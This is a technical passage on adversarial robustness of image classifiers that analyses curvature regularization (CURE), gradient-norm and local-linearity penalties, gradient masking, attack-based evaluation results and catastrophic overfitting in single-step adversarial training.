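The theorem's main weakness is its quadratic assumption. The Hessian at x describes how the gradient changes near x, and the theorem has no error term for changes farther away that the Hessian doesn't capture. Such changes are normal in a ReLU network, because its gradient jumps at the borders between linear regions. A guarantee for the real network needs a bound on curvature everywhere, which a later section covers.

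The theorem also keeps c and g fixed while ν varies, whereas training changes all three. Both bounds shrink as the gradient grows along a fixed direction, so a gentler slope can make a network more robust without changing its curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note this and warn that a small gradient can also create a false sense of security. As ‖g‖ approaches zero, the lower bound approaches √(2c/ν), or about 0.71 for c = 1 and ν = 4. A gradient attack that starts at an image where the gradient is zero has no slope to follow, even though an adversarial example lies 0.71 away.

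Finally, the theorem is about how far away adversarial examples are, and only upward curvature brings them closer, but downward curvature can still mislead an attack. On the two-pixel surface from the first section, the Hessian has an eigenvalue κ along the diagonal (1, 1), which leads to the maximum, and an eigenvalue −κ along (1, −1). FGSM goes to (1, −1), and the surface curves downward along the way.

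### From the Hessian to a difference of two gradients

Adversarial training lowers curvature, but that might not be why it makes networks robust. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a method they call curvature regularization (CURE) to lower curvature without training on adversarial examples, then checked whether the networks became more robust.

They start by penalizing the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. This equals the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squares of all the entries of the matrix. Nobody has to compute those entries, because for a random vector z with independent standard normal entries,

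λ₁² + … + λ_d² = ‖H‖_F² = average of ‖Hz‖²

Replacing Hz with the finite gradient difference gives

(1/h²) · average of ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

An accurate average would take many random directions, each of which needs another gradient, and most of them would add little because only a few directions have large curvature. The cosines of 0.43 and 0.90 suggest a shortcut, since they mean that the gradient itself points in a highly curved direction. So CURE uses one direction per image, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1:

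z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖

Training then minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty with weight β, which absorbs the factor 1/h²:

ℓ(x) + β · ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

This z is the FGSM direction, which single-step adversarial training also uses. After the step along z, adversarial training minimizes the loss at the new point, while CURE minimizes the change in the gradient. On the two-pixel surface, adversarial training with FGSM can improve its objective by raising κ. CURE discourages this because the gradient at FGSM's corner differs from the gradient at the centre by (−κ, κ), which makes the penalty 2κ².

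Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE for 20 epochs to normally trained networks, raising the step length h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and then holding it there. They probably meant 1.5 for pixel values from 0 to 1, where a step of that length changes each pixel by about 7/255, just under the test radius. They mention pixel values from 0 to 255, but on that scale the step would change each pixel by less than 0.03 brightness levels. Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, found the original setting less effective and instead compared gradients a full FGSM step apart.

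Penalizing curvature in one direction could leave it unchanged in the others, or even increase it. To check, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the full Frobenius norm during training from 100 random directions at each of 1,000 images. The norm fell along with the penalty, while accuracy under PGD rose. The final curvature profile was very similar to that of the adversarially fine-tuned network.

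### How robust the CURE networks are

At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported these accuracies for ResNet-18 and for WideResNet-28×10, a larger network:

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, 20-step PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
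| WideResNet, 20-step PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On CIFAR-10, CURE is 7.4 points behind adversarial training on the smaller network and 4.4 behind on the larger one, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues are generous in describing the two as on par. On SVHN, at a radius of 12/255, CURE reached 28.4% under 10-step PGD, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues, who trained from scratch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their results are slightly worse. They suggest that adversarial training may have higher-order effects that a penalty on second derivatives misses, or that they may have chosen h and β poorly. CURE still had a large effect, raising accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 41.4% without minimizing the loss on adversarial examples.

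CURE also takes less compute than strong adversarial training, because its penalty needs two backward passes per batch instead of around ten. Compute falls by less than the number of passes does, since differentiating a gradient takes more work than computing one. When Li and Spratling added CURE to single-step adversarial training, the time per batch rose from 0.047 to 0.162 seconds, about half the 0.326 seconds of training with 10-step PGD.

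Penalizing gradients may cause gradient masking, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried stronger attacks on the larger network. PGD with 40 or 100 steps lowered its accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. They also used SPSA, which estimates the slope from the model's outputs at randomly perturbed inputs and so doesn't depend on the computed gradient. Accuracy under SPSA was 44.5%, whereas masking would tend to make the gradient-free attack more damaging than PGD. On a batch of 1,000 images, the two attacks reached similar losses on each image, except for a few where SPSA found a clearly stronger perturbation.

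Qin and colleagues later attacked CURE with objectives based on differences between logits. Their strongest attack, the multi-targeted attack, aims at each wrong class in turn and succeeds if any attempt works. They tested published models and their own versions, which used the Wide-ResNet-28-8 architecture and a smooth activation function instead of ReLU.

| Model | Weak attack, 20 steps | Strong, untargeted | Multi-targeted |
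|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, published | 39.76% | 38.87% | 37.57% |
| Adversarial training, published | 48.89% | 45.92% | 44.54% |
| CURE, reimplemented | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| Adversarial training, reimplemented | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |

The reimplementation of CURE is 7.9 points more robust than the published model under the strongest attack. Qin and colleagues attribute their better baselines largely to the learning rate schedule, so poor settings probably explain part of the original shortfall. A still deeper network, Wide-ResNet-40-8, reached 45.51%, almost no further gain.

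The weak attack also estimated robustness more accurately for CURE than for adversarial training. Between the weakest and strongest attacks, accuracy fell by 3.1 points for the reimplemented CURE network and by 8.0 points for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training appeared to lead by 8.2 points under the weak attack, but its real lead over the lowest accuracy anyone found for CURE was at most about 3.4 points.

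AutoAttack gave a similar result. Croce and Hein used it to measure robust accuracies of 38.50% on the larger CURE network and 33.70% on the smaller one, 2.9 and 2.6 points below the original figures. The accuracy of the published adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell 3.0 points to 44.04%. These drops are small compared with those of the 13 defences that lost more than 10 points.

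On the larger network, Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy left 41.72% accuracy, slightly more than the 2018 PGD attack, and the gradient-free Square Attack left 47.69%. The whole drop came from the targeted version of Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio, which lowered accuracy to 38.50% by itself. So the original evaluation overestimated robustness because of the loss it attacked, and there is little sign that unreliable gradients were the cause.

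### Slope and curvature fall together

CURE shows that penalizing gradient differences produces real robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that reduced curvature causes the robustness gained from adversarial training and is "not a mere by-product" of it. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) repeated this conclusion, also based on regularizers that lower curvature.

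The correlation looks solid. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the boundary between classes rather than that of the loss. They examined boundary points around 50 CIFAR-10 test images, using a new method that they say corrects errors in earlier estimates. Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and flattened it, and the training method affected both much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. The difference in curvature was larger in the directions an attacker would use than in random ones. But since distance and flatness changed together, these measurements can't show that one caused the other.

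The loss can become less curved merely by becoming less steep, which is a problem for the causal claim. For example, suppose a two-class classifier has an exactly linear score, wᵀx plus a constant, and assigns probability 0.9 to an image's correct class. At that image, the logarithmic loss has a gradient of length 0.1‖w‖ and a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 0.09‖w‖², and the distance to the decision boundary is ln 9/‖w‖ ≈ 2.2/‖w‖.

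| ‖w‖ | Gradient length | Largest eigenvalue | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.2 |

Reducing the weights makes the classifier ten times as robust and lowers the curvature by a factor of 100. The robustness comes from the gentler slope, though someone comparing the curvature profiles might attribute it to the flatter surface. The score is linear in both cases, so FGSM finds the worst perturbation in both, and all of the curvature comes from the logarithmic loss.

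CURE does not rule this out, because its penalty also falls if all the gradients shrink. Multiplying the loss by 0.01 divides the penalty by 10,000 without changing the gradient's direction anywhere. Measurements by Li and Spratling suggest that something similar happens in real networks. They trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several regularizers on top of adversarial training. They measured curvature as the sum of the magnitudes of the 20 largest Hessian eigenvalues on test images. The table shows this sum and the size of the input gradient at the end of training, and accuracy under AutoAttack at the most robust point during training and at the end.

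| Training | Gradient size | Curvature | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 48.0 | 0.230 | 41.8% | 34.2% |
| Single-step + gradient norm penalty | 25.0 | 0.059 | 44.0% | 36.0% |
| Single-step + CURE | 18.9 | 0.018 | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| 10-step PGD | 30.9 | 0.117 | 46.5% | 40.4% |
| 10-step PGD + gradient norm penalty | 21.2 | 0.051 | 46.5% | 41.9% |
| 10-step PGD + CURE | 17.9 | 0.020 | 46.2% | 42.4% |
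| 10-step PGD + gradient alignment penalty | 28.3 | 0.063 | 45.0% | 39.0% |

CURE reduced the size of the gradient even more than the penalty designed for that purpose. We therefore can't tell how much of its robustness comes from lower curvature and how much from the smaller gradient.

Curvature is also a poor predictor of robustness across training methods. Single-step training with CURE ended with less than a sixth of the curvature of plain PGD training but was less robust. Adding the gradient alignment penalty, which encourages gradients to point the same way across the cube, nearly halved the curvature of PGD training but made the network slightly less robust. Adding CURE to PGD training improved robustness at the end of training, but not the best robustness reached during training. All of these robustness results were measured with AutoAttack, so a weak attack is unlikely to explain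 them.

Two other attempts to control curvature leave the question open. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, 2022) builds low curvature into the network with a modified smooth activation function and a constrained form of batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations. This improves robustness without adversarial training, but the method also controls the layers' slopes. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that adversarial training works best when the activation function has an intermediate amount of curvature. Its analysis concerns the Hessian with respect to the weights, so it applies only indirectly to input-space curvature.

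### Curvature as a result of weak training attacks

Causation may also run partly the other way, with the strength of the training attack affecting the curvature. Li and Spratling studied robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images late in adversarial training while it keeps rising on training images. This is why PGD training drops from 46.5% to 40.4% in the table. They found that curvature grows during this decline, even though the network is still training on adversarial examples.

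They also measured the effectiveness of the training attack, defined as the rise in loss it causes divided by the rise 50-step PGD causes. This ratio fell steadily during training. To test whether weaker attacks increase curvature or the reverse, they took a robust network, generated strong perturbations, and weakened them by either shrinking them or flipping the sign of some of their entries. They then trained the network on the weakened examples for one epoch. The weaker the examples, the more curved the loss became.

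They next varied the curvature by using these retrained networks and by adding random noise to a network's weights. Attacks were less effective on the more curved surfaces, and the drop was larger for FGSM than for 10-step PGD. This suggests a feedback loop in which a weaker attack constrains the gradients less, the surface becomes more curved, and the curvature weakens the next attack further. The degenerate minimum of single-step training looks like an extreme case. The loop also means that the low curvature of an adversarially trained network partly reflects the strength of its training attack.

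### A penalty on the slope alone

If a gentler slope accounts for much of the robustness, penalizing the slope should work without any penalty on curvature. Earlier attempts had given disappointing results on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, got much better ones on ImageNet with a Swin Transformer, a more recent type of image classifier. Their training objective, up to the weights and a rescaling of the pixels, is

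ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

This is the loss FGSM would reach if the loss were linear in the input. Training uses only unaltered images, and nothing in the formula penalizes curvature. At ε = 4/255, the model had 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training with 3-step PGD and 0% for ordinary training. It needed about 60% of the computation of adversarial training.

Two checks ease the usual concern that small gradients make gradient-based attacks fail and so overstate robustness. PGD on the model's own gradients left 54% accuracy, while adversarial examples transferred from the adversarially trained model left 63.59%, so the white-box attack was stronger. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success by only 0.02 percentage points.

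The method depends heavily on smooth activation functions. With ReLU, a ResNet-50 trained this way had only 6.82% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy was also severely reduced. Replacing ReLU with the smooth GeLU raised robust accuracy to 30.00%, close to the 32.64% from adversarial training with GeLU. The proposed explanation is that a ReLU network's gradient is discontinuous, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to work on a penalty that contains that gradient.

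Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then compared the curvature of the Swin models at clean images. They used Srinivas's normalized curvature, which is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient.

| Training | AutoAttack | Gradient length | Hessian norm | Normalized curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 28.7 | about 10⁶ | about 10⁴ |
| Gradient norm penalty | 51.58% | 0.31 | 0.79 | 2.15 |
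| Adversarial | 56.16% | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 |

Penalizing only the slope lowered the Hessian norm by about six orders of magnitude, so a method can reduce curvature without penalizing it directly. The adversarially trained model, which is the more robust of the two, has slightly higher normalized curvature and a slightly lower Hessian norm. Both differences are tiny compared with the variation between images, so neither is a sound basis for ranking the models. Curvature at the clean image therefore can't account for the gap of more than four points in their robust accuracy.

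Away from the image, the two models differ more. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved from clean images towards adversarial ones and found that the gradient and the normalized curvature grew much faster in the model with the gradient norm penalty. They also compared the loss at random points of the cube with a straight-line prediction from other points. The average squared error was 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ for the model with the penalty and 0.82 × 10⁻⁵ for the adversarially trained one. They suggest that the penalty may make the network overfit to the clean images, where it is computed. The loss would then have a gentle slope at the image but become steeper within the distance an attacker can move.

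## The local linearity regularizer and the number of attack steps in training

In 2019, Qin and colleagues proposed a regularizer that searches the whole cube at each training step for the point where the linear approximation of the loss has the largest error, and penalizes that error. A gradient norm penalty, by contrast, acts only at the training image. The idea for the regularizer came from an experiment on how many steps the attack in adversarial training needs.

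### From two attack steps to four

Qin and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 five times at ε = 8/255, changing only the number of PGD steps in the training attack. They measured the local linearity error γ on training images throughout, then tested each network with the multi-targeted attack, their strongest.

| PGD steps in training | Order of magnitude of γ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
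|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

The cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so an error of 10 in the linear prediction of the loss puts that probability off by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An error of 0.1 corresponds to a factor of only about 1.1.

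Nearly all of the change happens between two steps and four. Going from four steps to sixteen quadruples the attack's computation and adds 0.23 points. This pattern fits the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described for single-step training. A network can apparently also learn a loss surface that defeats a two-step search, whereas training against four steps produces a network that is actually more robust. These results come from one architecture on one dataset, so the threshold may differ for others.

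The first two networks had misleading gradients, but an attack that ran long enough could still use them. In a second experiment with one- and two-step training, on a slightly narrower network, an untargeted attack with 200 steps and 20 random restarts also reduced accuracy to 0.00%. Whether a gradient attack reveals that such a model is weak depends on how long the attack runs.

### A bound with two terms

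A short proof explains why γ should matter for robustness. For every perturbation δ in the cube,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

To prove it, add and subtract the predicted change δᵀ∇ℓ(x):

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = δᵀ∇ℓ(x) + [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)]

By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of the left side is at most the sum of the absolute values of the two terms on the right. The bracket is the linearization error at δ, and γ is the largest such error in the cube, so the bound follows. The proof requires only a gradient at x and assumes nothing about second derivatives.

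The first term is the linear change in the loss, which never exceeds ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. The second term, γ, bounds any further change caused by curvature. On the two-pixel surface with κ = 2, the first term is 0.9 at the corner (1, 1) and γ is 2, and the loss rises there by exactly their sum, 2.9. The gradient norm penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues controls only the first term.

If we knew γ exactly, the bound could prove that individual images are safe. An image is safe if ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + γ is below ln 2, because a loss below ln 2 means that the correct class has more than half the probability. But a gradient search gives only a lower bound on γ, so a sum that uses the measured value does not prove that an image is safe. For the same reason, a small measured γ rules out gradient masking less firmly than Qin and colleagues suggest. Their argument that gradient obfuscation cannot occur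 if the loss is linear near the training images holds for the true γ. But a network with saturated probabilities has gradients near zero at most points of the cube, and a search that follows them could report a small γ while a large error exists elsewhere.

### Training on the point of greatest non-linearity

The local linearity regularizer, or LLR, adds both terms of the bound to the ordinary loss:

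ℓ(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · |δ*ᵀ∇ℓ(x)|

Here δ* is the perturbation with the largest linearization error, and λ and μ are coefficients that the developer chooses. For each batch, the algorithm starts from a random point in the cube, takes a few gradient steps that increase the linearization error, and projects back into the cube after each step. It then updates the network's weights to reduce the objective at the point it found.

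Adversarial training lowers the loss at the perturbed image, whereas LLR penalizes the absolute gap between that loss and its linear prediction. To increase this gap, the search follows the gradient difference ∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x) or its negative. The search needs a random start because this difference is zero at the unperturbed image, so a search that started there would not move. CURE penalizes the size of a similar difference.

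LLR also rewards a network less for defeating the search. On the two-pixel surface, adversarial training with FGSM rewarded a larger κ. The linearization error there is κ|δ₁δ₂|, which grows with κ at every point off the two axes. Even at a random point, chosen without any search, the error averages κ/4, so training with LLR lowers κ. A deep network could still have high curvature in places that a short search misses, but LLR would penalize curvature in most other places.

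The third term of the objective measures the slope only in the direction of δ*. If the surface curves most at right angles to the gradient, this term is zero however steep the gradient is. This may matter little in practice, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the gradient tends to point in a highly curved direction, especially in robust networks.

Qin and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, the function log(1 + eᶻ), which follows ReLU closely but has no corner. Like the gradient norm penalty, their regularizer contains the input gradient, so it needs a smooth loss. They also used softplus in their baselines, which makes the comparison fair because softplus can help other methods too. On a Wide-ResNet-40-8, softplus raised the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training under the multi-targeted attack from 46.89% to 49.79%.

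### Why a small γ can force a gentle slope

The slope term might even be unnecessary. Qin and colleagues argue that for common losses, a small γ already limits the slope. They start from a quadratic model of the loss:

ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ(x) + ½ δᵀGδ + e(δ)

G is the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the Hessian the loss would have if the logits were exactly linear in the input. It contains the curvature of the softmax and the logarithm but none of the bending of the network itself, which ends up in the error e(δ). Rearranging shows that ½ δᵀGδ is at most γ + |e(δ)|. The slope and this curvature both depend on how δ moves the logits, and for the cross-entropy the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects them:

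|δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √( (2/p) · (γ + |e(δ)|) )

where p is the probability of the correct class. With p = 0.9, γ = 0.1 and no error, the slope can change the loss by at most 0.47 anywhere in the cube.

The argument depends on e(δ) being negligible. Qin and colleagues note that this kind of approximation works well in optimization, but they don't bound the error. The networks that need regularizing are also those whose logits curve the most.

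A more elementary argument gets a similar result without any approximation. The cross-entropy is never negative. Move the image by −ε · sign(∇ℓ(x)), the opposite of the FGSM step. The straight line predicts a loss of ℓ(x) − ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ there, and the real loss is at least zero, so the prediction is off by at least ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ − ℓ(x). Since γ is at least as large as this error,

ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ ≤ ℓ(x) + γ

Combined with the two-term bound, this means that the loss is at most 2ℓ(x) + 2γ everywhere in the cube, provided that the cube isn't cut off at the ends of the brightness scale and γ is again the true value. A loss surface that is low at the image and straight around it can't be steep, because the loss would otherwise drop below zero on the downhill side.

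With p = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the loss stays below 0.42, well under the ln 2 that guarantees a correct answer. With p = 0.7, the limit rises to 0.91, which is too high for that guarantee. So γ alone does less for images the classifier is unsure about, and an explicit penalty on the slope adds more for them.

The experiments agree fairly well. On CIFAR-10, training on γ alone gave 49.38% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack, and adding the slope term raised this to 51.13%. On ImageNet, where classifiers are less accurate and presumably less confident, the slope term helped more, raising accuracy under the untargeted attack from 41.3% to 47.0%.

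### Two inner steps instead of two attack steps

The clearest evidence that LLR is harder to defeat than adversarial training comes from training both with so few attack steps that adversarial training fails. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with one or two PGD steps, which maximized the loss for adversarial training and the linearization error for LLR, with LLR's slope term switched off.

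| Training | Inner steps | Clean accuracy | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 1 | 88.45% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 76.63% | 0.00% |
| γ penalty only | 1 | 93.03% | 1.60% |
| γ penalty only | 2 | 90.46% | 44.50% |

Training with the γ penalty produced a robust network using two inner steps, whereas adversarial training with two steps produced no robustness. The penalized network's distribution of γ on test images was also close to that of a network trained with 20-step PGD. Perturbations against the two-step adversarially trained network looked like random noise, which Qin and colleagues read as a sign of gradient obfuscation.

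One inner step was not enough for either method. In plots around one test image, a deer, the loss surface looked smooth whether LLR used one inner step or two. But the one-step network got almost every attacked image wrong, so a smooth-looking surface is weak evidence of robustness.

The saving on CIFAR-10 is smaller than it appears in the table. In the first experiment, four-step adversarial training had already reached 45.91%, although on a somewhat wider network. Two-step LLR uses half as many search steps, but each weight update takes more computation because it differentiates a gradient. Its clean accuracy is higher, though, at 90.46% compared with 87.70%. Later penalties on non-linearity, which the next section covers, need no inner search.

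### CIFAR-10 at full strength

For their main CIFAR-10 results, Qin and colleagues used ten inner steps, or fifteen for the deeper network, so these results show how robust LLR can be rather than how little computation it needs. They compared it with adversarial training and with TRADES, a variant that penalizes the difference between a model's outputs on an image and on its adversarial version. All three networks in the table are Wide-ResNet-28-8 models with softplus activations.

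| Training | Clean | Weak attack, 20 steps | Strong, untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training is 2.5 points ahead of LLR under the weak 20-step attack, but 2.3 points behind LLR, and also behind TRADES, under the multi-targeted attack. Testing with the 20-step attack alone would therefore have ranked the least robust of the three networks first.

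On the deeper Wide-ResNet-40-8, LLR reached 52.81%, compared with 52.58% for the best published competitor in Qin and colleagues' tests, a TRADES network with a different architecture. This difference is small enough to be a tie, and Qin and colleagues describe their result as matching the state of the art.

### ImageNet at two radii

LLR made a bigger difference on ImageNet, where the images are larger and multi-step attacks take more computation. Qin and colleagues used LLR with two inner steps to train a ResNet-152 at ε = 4/255. They compared it with adversarial training and a network with extra denoising layers, both trained with 30 steps. At 16/255, they used ten inner steps for LLR and took the baselines from earlier work.

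| Radius and training | Clean accuracy | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255, adversarial | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| 4/255, denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| 4/255, LLR | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| 16/255, adversarial | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| 16/255, denoising | 66.8% | 7.5% |
| 16/255, LLR | 51.2% | 6.1% |

At the smaller radius, LLR was more accurate on both clean and attacked images. Training with LLR took 7 hours on 128 Google TPU cores, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training. The test used only 1,000 images, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but the 7.3-point lead is much larger than that.

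There are two reasons for caution about the 4/255 comparison. First, nobody ran the multi-targeted attack on these networks, because it would have to target up to 999 wrong classes and could take days even on 50 GPUs. On CIFAR-10, that attack lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks more than that of LLR networks, so it might well have widened LLR's lead here, but this is a guess. Second, the adversarial training baseline used 30 steps, which is probably more than it needed. Four steps worked nearly as well as sixteen on CIFAR-10, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later trained a robust ImageNet model with three. LLR trained five times faster than the 30-step baseline, but its speed-up over a well-chosen shorter one would probably be smaller.

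At 16/255, LLR is no longer more robust than the baselines and loses 13 to 16 points of clean accuracy. Qin and colleagues speculate that this radius is too large for the problem to make sense. In one example, a photograph of a bobsled, the attack visibly erased the kerbs of the track and drew faint shapes on the white background. Such visible changes could explain why all three networks had less than 8% accuracy under attack, but not why LLR's clean accuracy fell so far. That drop may come from the low curvature LLR needs at this radius. For a given curvature, the Taylor bound on the linearization error grows with the square of the radius, so keeping γ constant over a cube four times as wide requires about a sixteenth of the curvature. A network that close to linear may have trouble fitting the clean images.

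### Does ordinary adversarial training still mask gradients?

When Qin and colleagues replaced an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 with the stronger multi-targeted attack, the LLR network's accuracy fell by 2.18 points, from 53.32% to 51.14%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell by 5.64 points, from 54.43% to 48.79%. They suggest that some obfuscation may remain under standard adversarial training, even when training uses many attack steps.

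The larger drop proves that the untargeted attack missed adversarial examples, but it could have missed them even if every gradient were accurate. The untargeted attack raises whichever wrong class has the highest logit, which need not be the easiest one to reach. Suppose that wrong class A trails the correct class by 1 and the attacker can narrow that gap by 0.9, while class B trails by 2 and the attacker can narrow that gap by 2.5 by changing other pixels. An attack that targets A falls 0.1 short, although targeting B would have succeeded. This can happen even when the logits are exactly linear, so some of the 5.64 points may come from the choice of target rather than from misleading gradients.

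Comparing the weak attack with the strong untargeted one separates the two somewhat better, since neither attack tries the classes in turn. Under the stronger attack, adversarial training lost another 2.8 points and LLR another 1.25. The attacks also maximize different losses, which confounds the comparison, but the result again suggests that the surface of the adversarially trained network was harder to search.

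The size of the effect varies a lot between adversarially trained networks. The published network of Mądry and colleagues lost only 1.38 points between the strong untargeted attack and the multi-targeted one. Softplus does not explain the difference, because an adversarially trained ReLU network with the deeper architecture lost 5.45 points. In 2020, Croce and Hein similarly compared untargeted and targeted Auto-PGD, both using the difference of logits ratio loss. The Mądry network lost 1.75 points, another adversarially trained network lost 3.33, and the released LLR network lost 2.61. LLR was in the middle of the range on that test, so the contrast between 2.18 and 5.64 points depends partly on the choice of baseline.

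None of these networks looks like a case of severe masking. In the same comparison, three other defences lost between 11 and 13 points when the attack became targeted, and the full AutoAttack lowered their published accuracies by 23 to 32 points. Severe masking would also tend to make a gradient-free attack stronger than a gradient-based one, but Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left the Mądry network with 53.10% accuracy, and Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy left it with 44.75%. Evaluation with an untargeted attack can still overestimate the robustness of a PGD-trained network by several points, enough to put methods in the wrong order.

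### A robust released model and failed reproductions

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models with AutoAttack, and the LLR model was the only one whose published accuracy the attack did not lower. The released Wide-ResNet-40-8 kept 52.84% accuracy, compared with a published 52.81%, a difference of three images out of 10,000. Croce and Hein attribute the agreement to the original evaluation, which used 200 iterations from 180 starting points per image and required far more computation than theirs. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left the network with 60.01% accuracy when run alone, so there is no sign that the network's gradients hide a weakness. A released TRADES network scored 53.08% at a marginally smaller radius, about the same as the LLR model.

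Other researchers have had trouble reproducing these results with networks they trained themselves. In *SOAR* (2020), which proposes a regularizer based on the second-order Taylor expansion, Ma, Faghri and colleagues report that they could reproduce neither LLR nor CURE. For CURE, they tried both a public implementation and their own. For LLR, they rely on *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), a study of how smooth various robust networks are, which they say failed to reproduce the method.

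The figures in that study are much lower. On CIFAR-10, at almost the same radius as before, its LLR network had 22.05% accuracy under 10-step PGD, compared with 43.51% for adversarial training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, LLR had 52.62% and adversarial training 82.25%. But the study did not try to get the best performance from any method, and the regularizer in its LLR network seems to have been too weak. The network classified every training image correctly, and its clean test accuracy was 91.44%, closer to that of the two networks trained on γ alone with one or two steps than to the full method's 86.83%. Its outputs also changed more than three times as fast within the cube as those of the adversarially trained network, though less than a quarter as fast as those of an ordinary one.

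LLR has many settings that could account for such a gap. For CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues used λ = 4 and μ = 3, gave the clean loss a weight of 2, and increased the radius from zero to 8/255 over the first 15 epochs. They also computed the batch normalization statistics on the clean images and reused them for the perturbed ones, because a shift in the statistics could otherwise be measured as non-linearity. So there is strong evidence that the released network is robust, but only weak evidence that the recipe works reliably when other people use it.

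The record for CURE is more mixed. The stronger reimplementation by Qin and colleagues was not independent, because Alhussein Fawzi co-wrote both their paper and the CURE paper. Li and Spratling, who worked on neither, got useful results with a modified version of CURE.

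## The sudden collapse of single-step adversarial training

LLR needs a short search at every training step. Training on FGSM examples takes less compute, but it often works well for most of a run and then fails within a single epoch. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, called this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network loses robustness to multi-step attacks while its accuracy under the training attack rises. The 2016 ImageNet model whose training had weakened the attack used against it ended in a similar state.

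Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded the collapse in a ResNet-18 that they trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. For the first 22 epochs or so there was no sign of trouble, and the average loss under PGD never exceeded the average loss under FGSM by more than 5%. Around epoch 23, several measurements on test images changed together:

| Measurement | Before the collapse | After it |
|---|---|---|
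| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

An alignment of 0.05 means that gradients within the cube are nearly at right angles to one another. The FGSM and PGD perturbations also stopped pointing in similar directions. A developer who monitored only the training attack would have seen robust accuracy double.

Unlike the slower robust overfitting, which affects only test images, a catastrophic collapse leaves the network with little robustness on training images too.

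Robustness and linearity disappear in the same epoch, so the table cannot show whether the loss of linearity causes the collapse or merely accompanies it. If it is a cause, linearity should start to decline before robustness does, and training that preserves linearity should prevent the collapse. Researchers have since tested both predictions, sometimes unintentionally.

### What a random start changes

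Wong and colleagues proposed starting FGSM from a random point η in the cube instead of from the image:

δ = Π( η + α · sign(∇ℓ(x + η)) )

Wong and colleagues recommended a step size α of 1.25ε for FGSM training with a random start. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a network trained this way had 45.10% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, compared with 0.02% for plain FGSM training. They suggested that the random start helps by making the training examples more diverse. Plain FGSM produces only corners of the cube, whereas a random start also produces points inside it.

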